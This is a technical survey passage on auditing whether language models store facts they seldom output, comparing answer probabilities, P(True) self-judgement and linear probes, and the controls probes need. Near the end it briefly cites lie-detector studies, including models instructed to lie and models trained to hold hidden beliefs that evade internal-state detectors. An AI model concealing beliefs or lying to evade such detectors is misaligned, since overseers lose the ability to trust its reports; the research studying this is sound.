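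These figures overstate how close the models came to the correct answer, because many answers can share a first token. In roughly four-fifths of the cases, the model chose a matching first token but then continued differently, such as with "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A few of these may be correct answers that the grader, a simple text match, missed because of their wording. In the clearer cases, which made up 3–10% of the wrong answers, the model chose a wrong first token although the correct ones had a probability of at least 0.2.

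Even in these cases, competition between wordings explains little in large instruction-tuned models. In the two largest, a single token typically held at least 99% of the total probability of correct first tokens, but a wrong token was more likely. When Yeom and colleagues merged the wordings before choosing the first token, they fixed only 1.8% and 2.4% of these failures in the two models, and 5.7% and 6.7% in their purely pretrained versions. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 2.4% of these failures is about four questions, compared with 1,659 wrong answers overall. Merging first tokens doesn't help when wordings split later, as with "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", so evaluators should still add up the probabilities of whole answers.

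The total probability of the correct first tokens is also hard to use when models answer in full sentences. The paper's main text reports that this total averaged 0.77 when such answers were wrong, but an appendix describes it as near zero for the same model.

### Prompt, tokenisation and temperature

The gold log-probability depends on the prompt. After Yeom and colleagues' short-answer prompt, the purely pretrained Qwen3.5 4B assigned 96–99% of its probability to a line break. An answer that starts immediately can therefore have at most about 4%, even if the model has learned it. The pretrained model got 2.0% of the questions right, against 24.6% for the instruction-tuned one, and much of that gap probably comes from the format. Evaluators can reduce the problem by adding the line break to the prompt, or by showing a few example questions with bare answers.

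Less obvious changes to the prompt matter too. When Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 prompts on a test of whether film reviews were positive, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy averaged 72.5% when answers were scored by raw probability, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points across prompts. To calculate the best-of-N limit, the evaluator has to use the prompt from the verifier's run. For the broader question of whether the model held the answer, it is better to choose several prompts in advance and report all the results. If the model reasons before it answers, the answer's probability is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could lead to it.

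*Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that the same text can also correspond to many token sequences, although a tokeniser always produces the same one. The full probability of an answer is the sum over all of these sequences, and *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing it exactly is intractable in general. Scoring only the tokeniser's sequence gives a slight underestimate, since models usually give the others little probability, according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025). A misplaced space can cause a larger error. "Volvo" with and without a leading space are usually different tokens, and scoring the wrong one can make a well-known answer look almost impossible. Evaluators can catch this by scoring an answer that the model often gives and comparing the computed probability with how often the answer appears in samples.

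First-token measures like the one Yeom and colleagues used depend even more on the tokeniser. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues found that the first token of an answer usually covers several characters in English but is mostly a single character in languages with non-Latin scripts. Many Russian answers begin with the same Cyrillic letter, so a high probability for that letter is weak evidence that the model was about to write the correct answer.

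A pass through the model gives probabilities at a temperature of 1. For a temperature $T$, the evaluator takes the model's score $y(v)$ for each token $v$ and recomputes the probabilities at every position:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{y(v)/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{y(u)/T}}$$

Temperature can have a large effect. If "Volvo" and "BMW" were single tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 would cut the chance that 64 samples contain "Volvo" from 54% to 6%. Cut-offs such as top-p can rule an answer out altogether. Evaluators have to calculate the best-of-N limit with the settings of the actual run. To test what the model held, they should use a temperature of 1 and no cut-off.

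### Rivals, common answers and guesses

No fixed probability separates answers a model holds from answers it doesn't. A value of 0.01 is strong support for one author if no other author has more than 0.001. It means little if thirty others have 0.03 each. This is a reason to rank the gold answer against wrong candidates, as the ranking score K does. Ranking also removes influences that affect all candidates equally. If a model wants to start with a line break, every bare name loses the same share of its probability, and the order stays the same. (Candidates can also be ranked by P(True), but that tests recognition.)

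Rank seems to be informative about what a model can do. When a model answered wrongly, Sok and colleagues gave it the first token of the gold answer and let it continue. This corrected about two-thirds of the errors where that token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but less than a third of those where it had ranked below the top thousand.

A model can still rank an answer highly just because that answer is common in general. Asked who wrote an obscure horror novel, it may put "Stephen King" first without knowing anything about the book, and sometimes it will be right. Holtzman and colleagues tested one GPT-3 model on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The model scored 61.1% when given the questions, but always choosing the answer it rated likelier without the question scored 62.2%.

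To control for this, evaluators can measure the same answer's probability on other questions of the same kind. Suppose a famous author's name has a probability of 0.02 on the audited question but averages 0.03 on questions about fifty other novels. The name is less likely than usual, so 0.02 is no evidence that the model knows who wrote this book. If an obscure author's name has a probability of 0.0005 on the audited question and one in a million on the others, the name is 500 times more likely than usual. That is better evidence that the model has stored a link between the book and the author, although the title may also make the name more likely by suggesting a language or country.

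Hayes and colleagues ran a similar control by testing whether the model would produce emails it had never seen. It had at least a 0.9 probability of producing an email within 500,000 tries for 4.4% of the training emails, but for only 0.3% of the unseen ones. Short answers need such a control even more, because a surname or a manufacturer is much easier to guess than 50 tokens in a row.

Guesses alone can produce a large gain when there are many samples. In Gekhman and colleagues' test, a perfect verifier choosing among 1,000 samples would have answered 44.3% of the questions correctly on average, against 21.2% for greedy decoding. They think some of the correct samples their probe failed to pick were lucky guesses. If a model spreads its probability evenly over twenty plausible firms, the right one has a probability of 0.05, and 64 samples will include it 96% of the time. If a verifier then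 picks that firm from the model's candidates, the knowledge of which one is right came from the verifier.

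## Testing whether the model recognises the gold answer: self-judgement and probes

Gemma could hold the fact even if its probability of writing "Volvo Buses" is as low as one in a billion, because a model may be able to recognise an answer that it almost never writes. Evaluators can test this by asking the model whether each candidate answer is correct, or by training a probe on the internal states that the model computes when it processes a candidate. Both methods score every candidate. Evaluators can then calculate the ranking score K, the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, and compare it with the K based on the probability of writing each answer.

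### Asking the model: P(True)

The first method comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They asked a model a question and sampled an answer. They then gave the model a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The model didn't have to write a reply, because they took the probability of each option directly from its output. Gekhman and colleagues called the options "CORRECT" and "INCORRECT" and used only the scores $y_A$ and $y_B$ that the model gives to the letters:

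$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{y_A}}{e^{y_A} + e^{y_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(y_A - y_B)}}$$

If $y_A$ is 5 and $y_B$ is 2, P(True) is 0.95. The calculation excludes all other tokens, so it doesn't matter if the model's most likely first token is a line break. The name is slightly misleading because the model chooses a letter that stands for "true", not the word itself.

Kadavath and colleagues tested pretrained models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, code and other tasks. When the candidates were options from existing multiple-choice tests, the largest model was well calibrated, meaning about 80% of the answers it rated at 0.8 were correct. It did worse on its own samples. Without worked examples in the prompt, its calibration was poor and most of its ratings were close to 0.5. A model's own mistakes are the wrong answers it finds most plausible, so they are hard for it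 to reject. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models. Self-judgement almost always improved with model size.

Accuracy also improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt included five of the model's own samples for comparison. This variant is less suitable for an audit because the samples can show which answers the model gives often. If the same name appears three times among the five, P(True) can partly measure how often the model produces that name, as well as whether it recognises the name as correct.

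### Ranking instead of accepting or rejecting

Counting an answer as recognised when P(True) is above 0.5 would be useless for the Volvo question, because Gemma gave more than 0.9 to both correct answers and also to the incorrect answers "BMW" and "BMW Group".

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how far such a cut-off can mislead. They gave Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 proposed conclusions to logical arguments. Half of the conclusions followed from the premises, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model always scored "YES" above "NO", so it accepted every conclusion and its accuracy was exactly 50%. But the difference between the two scores was usually larger for valid conclusions. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that this difference is larger for a random valid conclusion than for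 a random invalid one, was 0.887. Raising the cut-off above zero increased accuracy to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect on accuracy and hardly changed the AUC. Kadavath and colleagues had likewise found that worked examples mainly improved calibration, and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

This problem doesn't affect K because K depends only on the order of the scores. For the same reason, poor calibration doesn't lower K as long as it affects all candidates alike. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of models trained on human ratings by raising the temperature to 2.5. Doing this to P(True) would change its values but not their order. Evaluators can also rank candidates by $y_A - y_B$, which gives the same order as P(True) but reduces the risk of false ties when several P(True) values are close to 1.

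The choice of labels is a more serious concern. When Villuri and colleagues told Qwen3 4B to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The model ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, although it did well with "YES" and "NO". Kadavath's and Gekhman's prompts also use letters, but with "A" for true, which may be easier. Evaluators can swap the letters and test both versions on facts the model certainly knows. A badly chosen P(True) prompt makes a model seem to recognise less than it does, which exaggerates any advantage of a probe.

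### Building a linear probe

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. To build a probe, evaluators first put a question and a candidate answer together exactly as if the model had written the answer. They run the model once on this text and save one hidden state per layer, usually at the last token of the answer. They repeat this for many answers that they have labelled as correct or wrong. They then fit a logistic classifier for each layer $\ell$:

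$$S(q,a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_\ell(q,a) + b)}}$$

Here $h_\ell(q,a)$ is the hidden state, and fitting means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $S$ is close to 1 for correct answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. The language model's parameters stay fixed. The evaluators keep the layer whose probe does best on a separate development set. If they chose it on the test questions, the best score would be partly due to chance, since a model has dozens of layers to choose from.

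When the model answers in full sentences, it matters which token the probe reads. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared several positions in answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, a probe on the last token of the whole reply had an AUC of 0.71. A probe on the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, had an AUC of 0.85. The better of two versions of P(True) had an AUC of 0.74.

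A probe can have a high AUC over a whole test set without recognising which answer to a question is correct. If it only detects whether a question is easy for the model, it will give high scores to answers on easy questions, which are mostly correct, and low scores to answers on hard ones, even if it can't tell "Volvo" from "BMW". K avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same question.

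Gekhman and colleagues chose their training data to keep the probe from learning something other than correctness. If they had labelled the answers that a model gave, most correct answers would have come from questions it knew and most wrong ones from questions it didn't. The probe might then have learnt to separate known from unknown questions. If they had used made-up wrong answers, the model would have assigned them very low probability, and the probe might have learnt to measure likelihood.

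They therefore used questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, assuming that it probably knew these facts. The greedy answer became the correct example. For the wrong example, they drew 200 more answers at a temperature of 2, which makes unusual answers much more common, and picked an incorrect one at random. This gave 2,000 questions with one correct and one wrong answer each, 500 for each of the four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author). A single probe covered all four relations. Half as many questions gave almost the same performance, so more data of this kind would probably not have helped much.

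The researchers didn't test whether other training data would have produced a worse probe. The data they used also has a weakness, because every correct example was the model's first choice and matched the dataset's wording. The probe could have learnt to favour likely answers, or names written in the dataset's style. A preference for that style would raise its scores for gold answers that the researchers later added by hand.

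### Probe against self-judgement in three models

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. They compared the probe with three external scores, which need only the model's output probabilities: the raw probability of writing the answer, the length-normalised probability, and P(True).

The probe had a higher average K than any external score for all three models on all four relations, and every difference was statistically significant. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score in relative terms, so an external K of 0.5 would correspond to a probe K of 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues mention training data, training methods and architecture as possible reasons for this variation between models, but they didn't test any of them.

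P(True) was the best external score in every comparison. For Llama, it came fairly close to the probe, while the two probability scores were much further behind. Asking Llama to judge a candidate therefore reveals most of what the probe can find, even when the model is unlikely to write the correct answer. Self-judgement is useful for an audit because some developers share output probabilities but not hidden states.

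These gaps mean that a verifier can improve a model's answers without adding any facts. A linear probe on Gemma's own hidden states beats Gemma's P(True), so an outside verifier that ranks Gemma's candidates better than P(True) does not necessarily have information that Gemma lacks. Evaluators should also compare the verifier with the probe before crediting it with outside knowledge.

The 40% gap is between the probe and the best of three scores, each tried with one prompt. A better P(True) prompt could narrow it, and a better probe could widen it. Gekhman and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, but this worked poorly.

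### The Volvo question under all four scores

For the question about the maker of the Volvo B58, Gekhman and colleagues list six candidates, two correct and four wrong, which gives eight correct-incorrect pairs.

| Candidate | Label | Raw probability | Normalised probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | correct | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | correct | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
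| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | wrong | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | wrong | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Raw probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", which gives three correctly ordered pairs. "Volvo Buses" ranks last and adds none, so K is 3/8. Length normalisation moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which reduces K to 2/8.

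P(True) ranks the gold answer very differently. "Volvo Buses" now beats "BMW", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", but it ties with "BMW Group", and a tie counts as a failure. "Volvo" beats only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", so the gold answer wins five of the eight pairs. When Gemma is shown the gold answer, it gives it a high P(True), but no higher than that of the strongest wrong answer.

The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, but all six answers score below 0.5, so it would have rejected every one if evaluators had used that threshold to judge answers individually. The ranking is also less secure than it looks. "Volvo" leads "BMW Group" by only 0.015, and a random order would put both correct answers on top one time in fifteen. Both correct answers also contain a word from the question, so a preference for matching words would have produced the same result. This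 example illustrates how the scores differ, but showing that the probe does better than chance would require results across many questions.

### Answers the models recognised but never wrote

For an average of 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the hand-added gold answer above every wrong candidate, although the model hadn't written it in any sample.

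The stricter definition requires no correct sample in any wording, a probability below 0.01 for the gold answer, and a K* of 1 for the probe. 7.2% of questions met it, or roughly 125 per model. The Volvo question isn't one of them, because Gemma wrote "Volvo" in some of its samples, which counts as correct.

Luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases. If 56% of the questions had no correct sample and 7.2% met the strict definition, the probe ranked the gold answer first in about one in eight of the questions the model never answered correctly. Random ranking would match that rate only if there were about seven wrong candidates per question, and a thousand samples on a question the model can't answer should usually contain many more. Some of the 7.2% may still be lucky, especially where the model kept repeating a few wrong names.

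Raw probability never produced such a case. Adding the gold answer didn't raise the share of perfect rankings in any of the twelve combinations of model and relation, and lowered it in seven. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples has a very low probability, so it almost always ranks below some wrong answer that did appear. An auditor using only probability would therefore have concluded that all of these answers were missing from the model.

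Whether the model recognises these answers makes no practical difference for best-of-N, because 1,000 samples is already more than most systems can practically draw. These cases matter more for reward training, because if a trained model starts to give one of these answers, the base model may already have held it.

### What a verifier can add when it selects an answer

Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose one answer from the 1,000 samples. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

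| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, gold answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect selector | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

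The probe's accuracy is 10.4 points higher than that of one random sample. Greedy decoding, which needs no verifier, accounts for 7.9 of those points, so the probe improves on the greedy answer by only 2.5 points, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Choosing the most probable sample, which also needs no verifier, accounts for 1.1 of the 2.5 points, and the hidden states add the other 1.4. A verifier that raised accuracy by the same 2.5 points would have done no more than this probe, which uses the model's own states and a training set of 2,000 other questions.

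The gain from 23.7% to 32.0% comes from gold answers that the model never wrote. The probe would choose them if they were among the samples, but no verifier can select an answer that was not sampled. To recover them, developers would need to change how the model generates answers, for example by rewording the question or training the model. If a new generation method recovers these 8.3 points, the probe results suggest that the facts were already in the model.

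The perfect selector always picks a correct sample if there is one, and it scores 20.6 points higher than the probe. The difference comes from questions where the model wrote a correct answer at least once in 1,000 tries but the probe preferred a wrong one. A real verifier that gets these questions right is probably using information the model lacked, for example from a database or a search engine, though the model may have held the fact in a form this probe couldn't detect. The last two rows of the table improve on the probe mostly through different questions, so 32.0% isn't an intermediate step towards 44.3%. The perfect selector chooses only among answers the model wrote, while the added gold answers are ones it didn't write.

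A large gap in K doesn't guarantee a large gain from selection. Gemma had the widest gap between the probe and the best external score, but selecting with the probe raised its accuracy by only one point over greedy decoding. K counts every pair, so a probe can raise it a lot by moving correct answers from the bottom of the list to the middle, but selection improves only when a correct answer reaches the top. Gekhman and colleagues didn't report the accuracy of selecting answers with P(True), so it isn't clear how much of the probe's small gain required access to hidden states.

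### Earlier evidence from 30 samples

Before the work on Gemma, Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among a model's answers. They sampled 30 answers per question and kept the one with the highest probe score. For the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, accuracy on TriviaQA was 63% with greedy decoding, 67% with a majority vote and 71% with the probe. On mathematics problems, accuracy was 55% with greedy decoding and 70% with the probe.

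The probe sometimes picked the correct answer even when the model nearly always gave the same wrong one. When asked which town in south-east Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe chose Blaenavon, which is correct. Among TriviaQA questions where one wrong answer made up at least half of the samples but a correct one also appeared, the probe was right 53% of the time and a random sample 15% of the time. A majority vote necessarily scored zero, because the researchers had selected questions on which the most frequent answer was wrong.

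Any method that sometimes rejects the most frequent answer will also get some questions wrong that a majority vote would get right. Where the model was usually right but made occasional mistakes, a majority vote scored 99% and the probe only 89%. In purely pretrained models, these losses cancelled the gains. The pretrained Mistral 7B scored 63% on TriviaQA with greedy decoding, 65% with a majority vote and 62% with the probe. For the pretrained Llama 3 8B, the probe and the majority vote both scored 68%. The probes in this study learnt from the models' greedy answers across many questions, so they may have partly learnt to tell easy questions from hard ones, a problem that Gekhman and colleagues later tried to avoid.

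Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one dataset seldom did better on another than a simple score based on output probabilities. The exceptions were tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. An evaluator auditing factual answers should therefore train the probe on factual questions of the same kind. A probe's failure on kinds of question it wasn't trained on is weak evidence that the model lacks the answers.

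### Later tests and larger models

Gekhman and colleagues tested no model above nine billion parameters because each question needs 1,000 samples, a judge's verdicts and several scores per candidate. They therefore measured the 40% gap only in small models. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, where probes picked the right option more often than the models did. This extends the finding to other tasks but not to larger models, and it compares the probes with the models' answers rather than with P(True).

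Villuri and colleagues offer the most direct challenge, arguing that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the model's output scores but is obscured by a badly placed cut-off. In their logic task, the probe's AUC exceeded that of the difference between the "YES" and "NO" scores by 0.076 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter one. If this trend continued, a probe would be almost unnecessary for large models.

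But their explanation doesn't account for the gap on factual questions. Ranking by the difference between two output scores is the same as ranking by P(True), which Gekhman and colleagues had already compared with the probe, and K doesn't use a cut-off. The tasks also differ in that the logic prompts contain all the premises, so the model doesn't have to recall a stored fact.

The probe's advantage also shrinks partly because the larger model's output scores already had an AUC of 0.980, so the probe could have added at most 0.020. It still removed about 40% of the remaining ranking errors, compared with about two-thirds in the smallest model. On this measure, the probe's usefulness falls with model size, but much more slowly than its raw AUC gain does. The results support judging a probe against P(True), but they don't establish that P(True) is enough for facts.

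*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's hidden states often did about as well, mainly because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where the two models differed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The main results come from models with seven to nine billion parameters, but a 32-billion-parameter model followed the same overall trends, which suggests that larger models also have some internal signal of their own about facts. These probes don't test whether a model recognises the gold answer, because a score based only on the question is the same for every candidate and can't rank "Volvo" above "BMW".

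Outsiders usually can't access the hidden states of the largest commercial models, so the evidence comes from the models' answers. Calderon and colleagues found recall failures in such models, especially for obscure facts, which is consistent with large models holding more than they write. But they didn't examine internal states, so their results don't show whether a probe would recognise more than P(True) does.

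A probe can also select correct answers by relying on surface features such as length and formatting. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe that chose among four answers was right on 34 of 39 questions, but a selector that used only such features was right on 35. Using short names as answers reduces these cues but doesn't eliminate them. Even a probe that ranks names correctly may only be detecting which ones sound plausible, and *LUMOS* (2026) points out that probing studies rarely check what the model saw in training.

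## Checking that a probe reads stored knowledge

A probe is trained on answers that people or a judge model have labelled, so it can learn things from the labels that the language model never stored. Suppose "Columbia Records" is the correct answer to many of the training questions about record labels. The probe can learn to score this name highly, and it will then rank the answers to some test questions correctly even if the model stores nothing about the artists. It could also learn that correct answers tend to look like database entries. Evaluators have to rule out such shortcuts before they treat a high ranking score K as evidence of stored knowledge.

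### Separate facts and random labels

Gekhman and colleagues kept the audited facts out of the probe's training set, but they don't report removing training questions that had the same gold answer as a test question. A stricter split would put all questions with the same answer in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe could not learn from its training labels to favour a test answer such as "Columbia Records".

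A probe can also succeed by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens. Their probes read the internal states of ELMo, an early language model, and predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict those. Random tags follow no grammar, so a probe can only memorise them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the network, so the network's success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

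Probes for factual answers can easily memorise their training labels. Each hidden state of Llama 3 8B contains 4,096 numbers, and Gekhman and colleagues' training set had 4,000 labelled answers. A linear classifier with one weight per number can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 examples, including a random one, so its accuracy on the training answers is not evidence that it reads stored knowledge.

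To check K, evaluators can train many probes on randomized labels, flipping a coin for each training question to decide whether to swap the labels of its correct and wrong answers. The average K of these probes on the test questions will be about 0.5, because each probe is as likely to prefer wrong answers as correct ones. The spread is more informative because it shows how often a probe gets a high K by chance. If one in twenty of these probes reaches a K of 0.6, then a K of 0.6 from the real probe is weak evidence that it reads stored knowledge.

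This test doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe relies on popularity. Shuffling the labels at random also breaks the link between popular names and correct answers, so a probe that uses only popularity will easily beat the shuffled versions. A better control keeps the suspected shortcut and removes everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success from hidden states at different positions in a text. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still had a higher AUC than the controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For factual answers, evaluators could shuffle labels in a way that preserves how often each name is correct. If "Columbia Records" is correct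 in eight of its ten appearances, the shuffle would keep eight correct labels but assign them to random appearances of the name.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are a poor stand-in for real language because the ideal probe for Hewitt and Liang's random tags is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random parameters, so the control score depends on the model's states as well as on the probe. Low selectivity is a reason to suspect a probe of memorising, but it doesn't measure how much of the probe's score comes from memorising.

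### Untrained and weaker models

Evaluators can also train the same probe on a copy of the model with random parameters. This copy stores no facts, but different words still produce different hidden states. A probe on these states can learn which names are often correct and detect whether an answer repeats a word from the question. If it reaches a K of 0.6 and the probe on the trained model reaches 0.7, the labels and the wording could account for much of the result.

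A weaker trained model is a stricter comparison because it also encodes which answers sound plausible. But if a probe on the weaker model does equally well, that model may hold the same facts. Ashuach and colleagues had a similar problem with their question-only probes, because two models typically both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions.

On trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes on a model's own states had an AUC 0.015 to 0.034 higher than probes on the best rival's states, averaged over layers. The advantage was near zero in early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that a model retrieves facts partway through its computation. This advantage is small, but other models' states could not explain it. An audit could use the same design with K by comparing the two models' probes on questions that only one model can answer.

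### What the text alone gives away

A simpler baseline uses only features of the question, such as its year, subject, length and keywords, and no hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier on these features and counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it clearly beats the classifier. According to the paper, probing studies usually omit this control. The paper also points out that if the hard questions in a test set are all about events after the model's training data ends, a probe can predict failure just by detecting "2025" in the question. The remedy is to include questions about obscure older facts that the model also gets wrong.

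Ranking the answers to one question removes this whole class of shortcuts, but features of the answer can still raise K.

Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions of logical arguments. For a four-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible answer, including its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, while probes on the model's hidden states reached 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which surface features could identify. Grading answers by keyword overlap made the problem worse, because the labels then depended partly on surface features, and probes seemed to detect correctness even on new kinds of argument.

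Hidden states sometimes add information. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* examined responses that had not stated an answer in their first 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct, with an AUC of 0.758. A classifier using word counts from the prompt and the same 48 tokens had an AUC of 0.641.

Evaluators can remove the question to see how much a probe's score depends on the answer alone. Villuri and colleagues similarly removed the premises in their test of ready-made conclusions. The probe's AUC was 0.962 with the premises in the prompt and still 0.817 without them. Many of the false conclusions were negated sentences that sounded implausible on their own. When the false conclusion instead swapped the roles of two things in the true one, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them. For factual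 questions, evaluators can put the same candidate answers after a different question of the same kind. If "Volvo Buses" also scores higher than "BMW" when the question is about a car made by BMW, the higher score comes from the name itself.

### A false answer to match the added gold answer

Adding the gold answer by hand could also let a probe pick it out by its source, since the wrong candidates all come from the model's samples and the added answer comes from the dataset. Any trait that differs between the two sources could be enough. For example, a probe that scored unusual answers higher would favour a name that the model never wrote in 1,000 tries.

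Gekhman and colleagues' training data make this explanation unlikely. Their correct examples were probable answers and their wrong ones were often improbable, so a probe that picked up on probability would have learnt to prefer probable answers and rank the added ones low. It is harder to rule out that the probe prefers the dataset's wording, because every correct training example matched it.

Training data can also deliberately separate truth from probability. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) does this with yes/no questions and an instruction to always give the wrong answer. The wrong answer then gets more than 99% of the probability shared by the two options, but the labels still match the facts. A probe that tracks only how likely an answer is will fail on these examples.

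A direct test would add a false answer that resembles the gold answer in every respect except being right:

1. For each question whose gold answer the model never wrote, take the gold answers of other questions of the same kind, such as other manufacturers.
2. Choose the one whose probability, given the audited question, is closest to that of the real gold answer. Check that the model never wrote it either and that it is actually wrong.
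3. Rank the real gold answer against the model's sampled wrong answers, then rank the false one against the same samples.
4. Compare how often each comes first.

Suppose the probe ranks the real gold answer first on 130 of 1,000 such questions. If it ranks the false answer first on 125, it is mostly detecting that someone added an answer. If it ranks the false answer first on only 20, wording and rarity can explain only a small part of the 130. Evaluators should also compare the two answers directly, since a probe without relevant information would rank the real one higher only about half the time.

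No published study seems to have run this control on factual questions, and Gekhman and colleagues report no such test. The case for it rests on reasoning, and nobody knows how many of the answers their model never wrote would pass it. The nearest published design is a maze task by Villuri and colleagues, in which an ant walks across a grid and the model judges a claim about where the ant ends up. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the claim alone did not show whether it was true, and a probe without the path scored exactly 0.500. With the path, the AUC was 0.704 for walks of two or three steps and 0.581 for longer ones. These scores are much lower than in the logic task, but the wording of the claim cannot explain them.

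### Why truth probes often fail on new material

Probes that separate true statements from false ones often fail when the material changes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding by Levinstein and Herrmann that one well-known type of probe did not work on negated versions of its training sentences. A probe that accepts "Paris is in France" but misjudges "Paris is not in France" may have learnt which words go together.

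Either the probe or the model could cause such a failure. To find out which, Haller and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same altered text. They added typos or stray punctuation to statements, put them in Yoda's word order from *Star Wars*, translated them into French and Spanish, or negated them. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability.

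On simple unaltered statements, linear probes, non-linear probes and P(True) all had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three got worse as perplexity rose, and P(True) declined about one and a half times as steeply as the linear probe. The decline was about as steep on questions the model had answered correctly. Translation hurt performance more than its perplexity would predict. Haller and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge in a shallow form tied to familiar wording.

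The results only partly support this. They show that unfamiliar wording makes facts harder to read from the hidden states, but not whether the problem is in storage or retrieval. For example, a typo in "Volvo B58" may prevent the model from identifying the bus, even if it has securely stored who makes it. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their alterations are unnatural.

Their results on negation are more encouraging, because non-linear probes trained on negated statements did as well as before. This suggests that the earlier failure came from the trained probe, not the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) traces much of the problem to the choice of layer. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards, but probes in the middle layers handled them well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum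 Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models encode both general and subject-specific signals of truth. Training on several subjects together can recover the general signals even when a probe trained on one subject fails on another.

These failures matter less for an audit than for a lie detector. A probe that works only on questions about authors is good enough to rank authors, as long as evaluators don't present it as a general test of truth.

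A probe fitted before reward training may be less reliable afterward. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open models and found that they worked better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie. But both detectors that read internal states did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Reward training for correct answers is a milder change, but evaluators should still fit a new probe to the trained model.

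### Information the model holds but may not use

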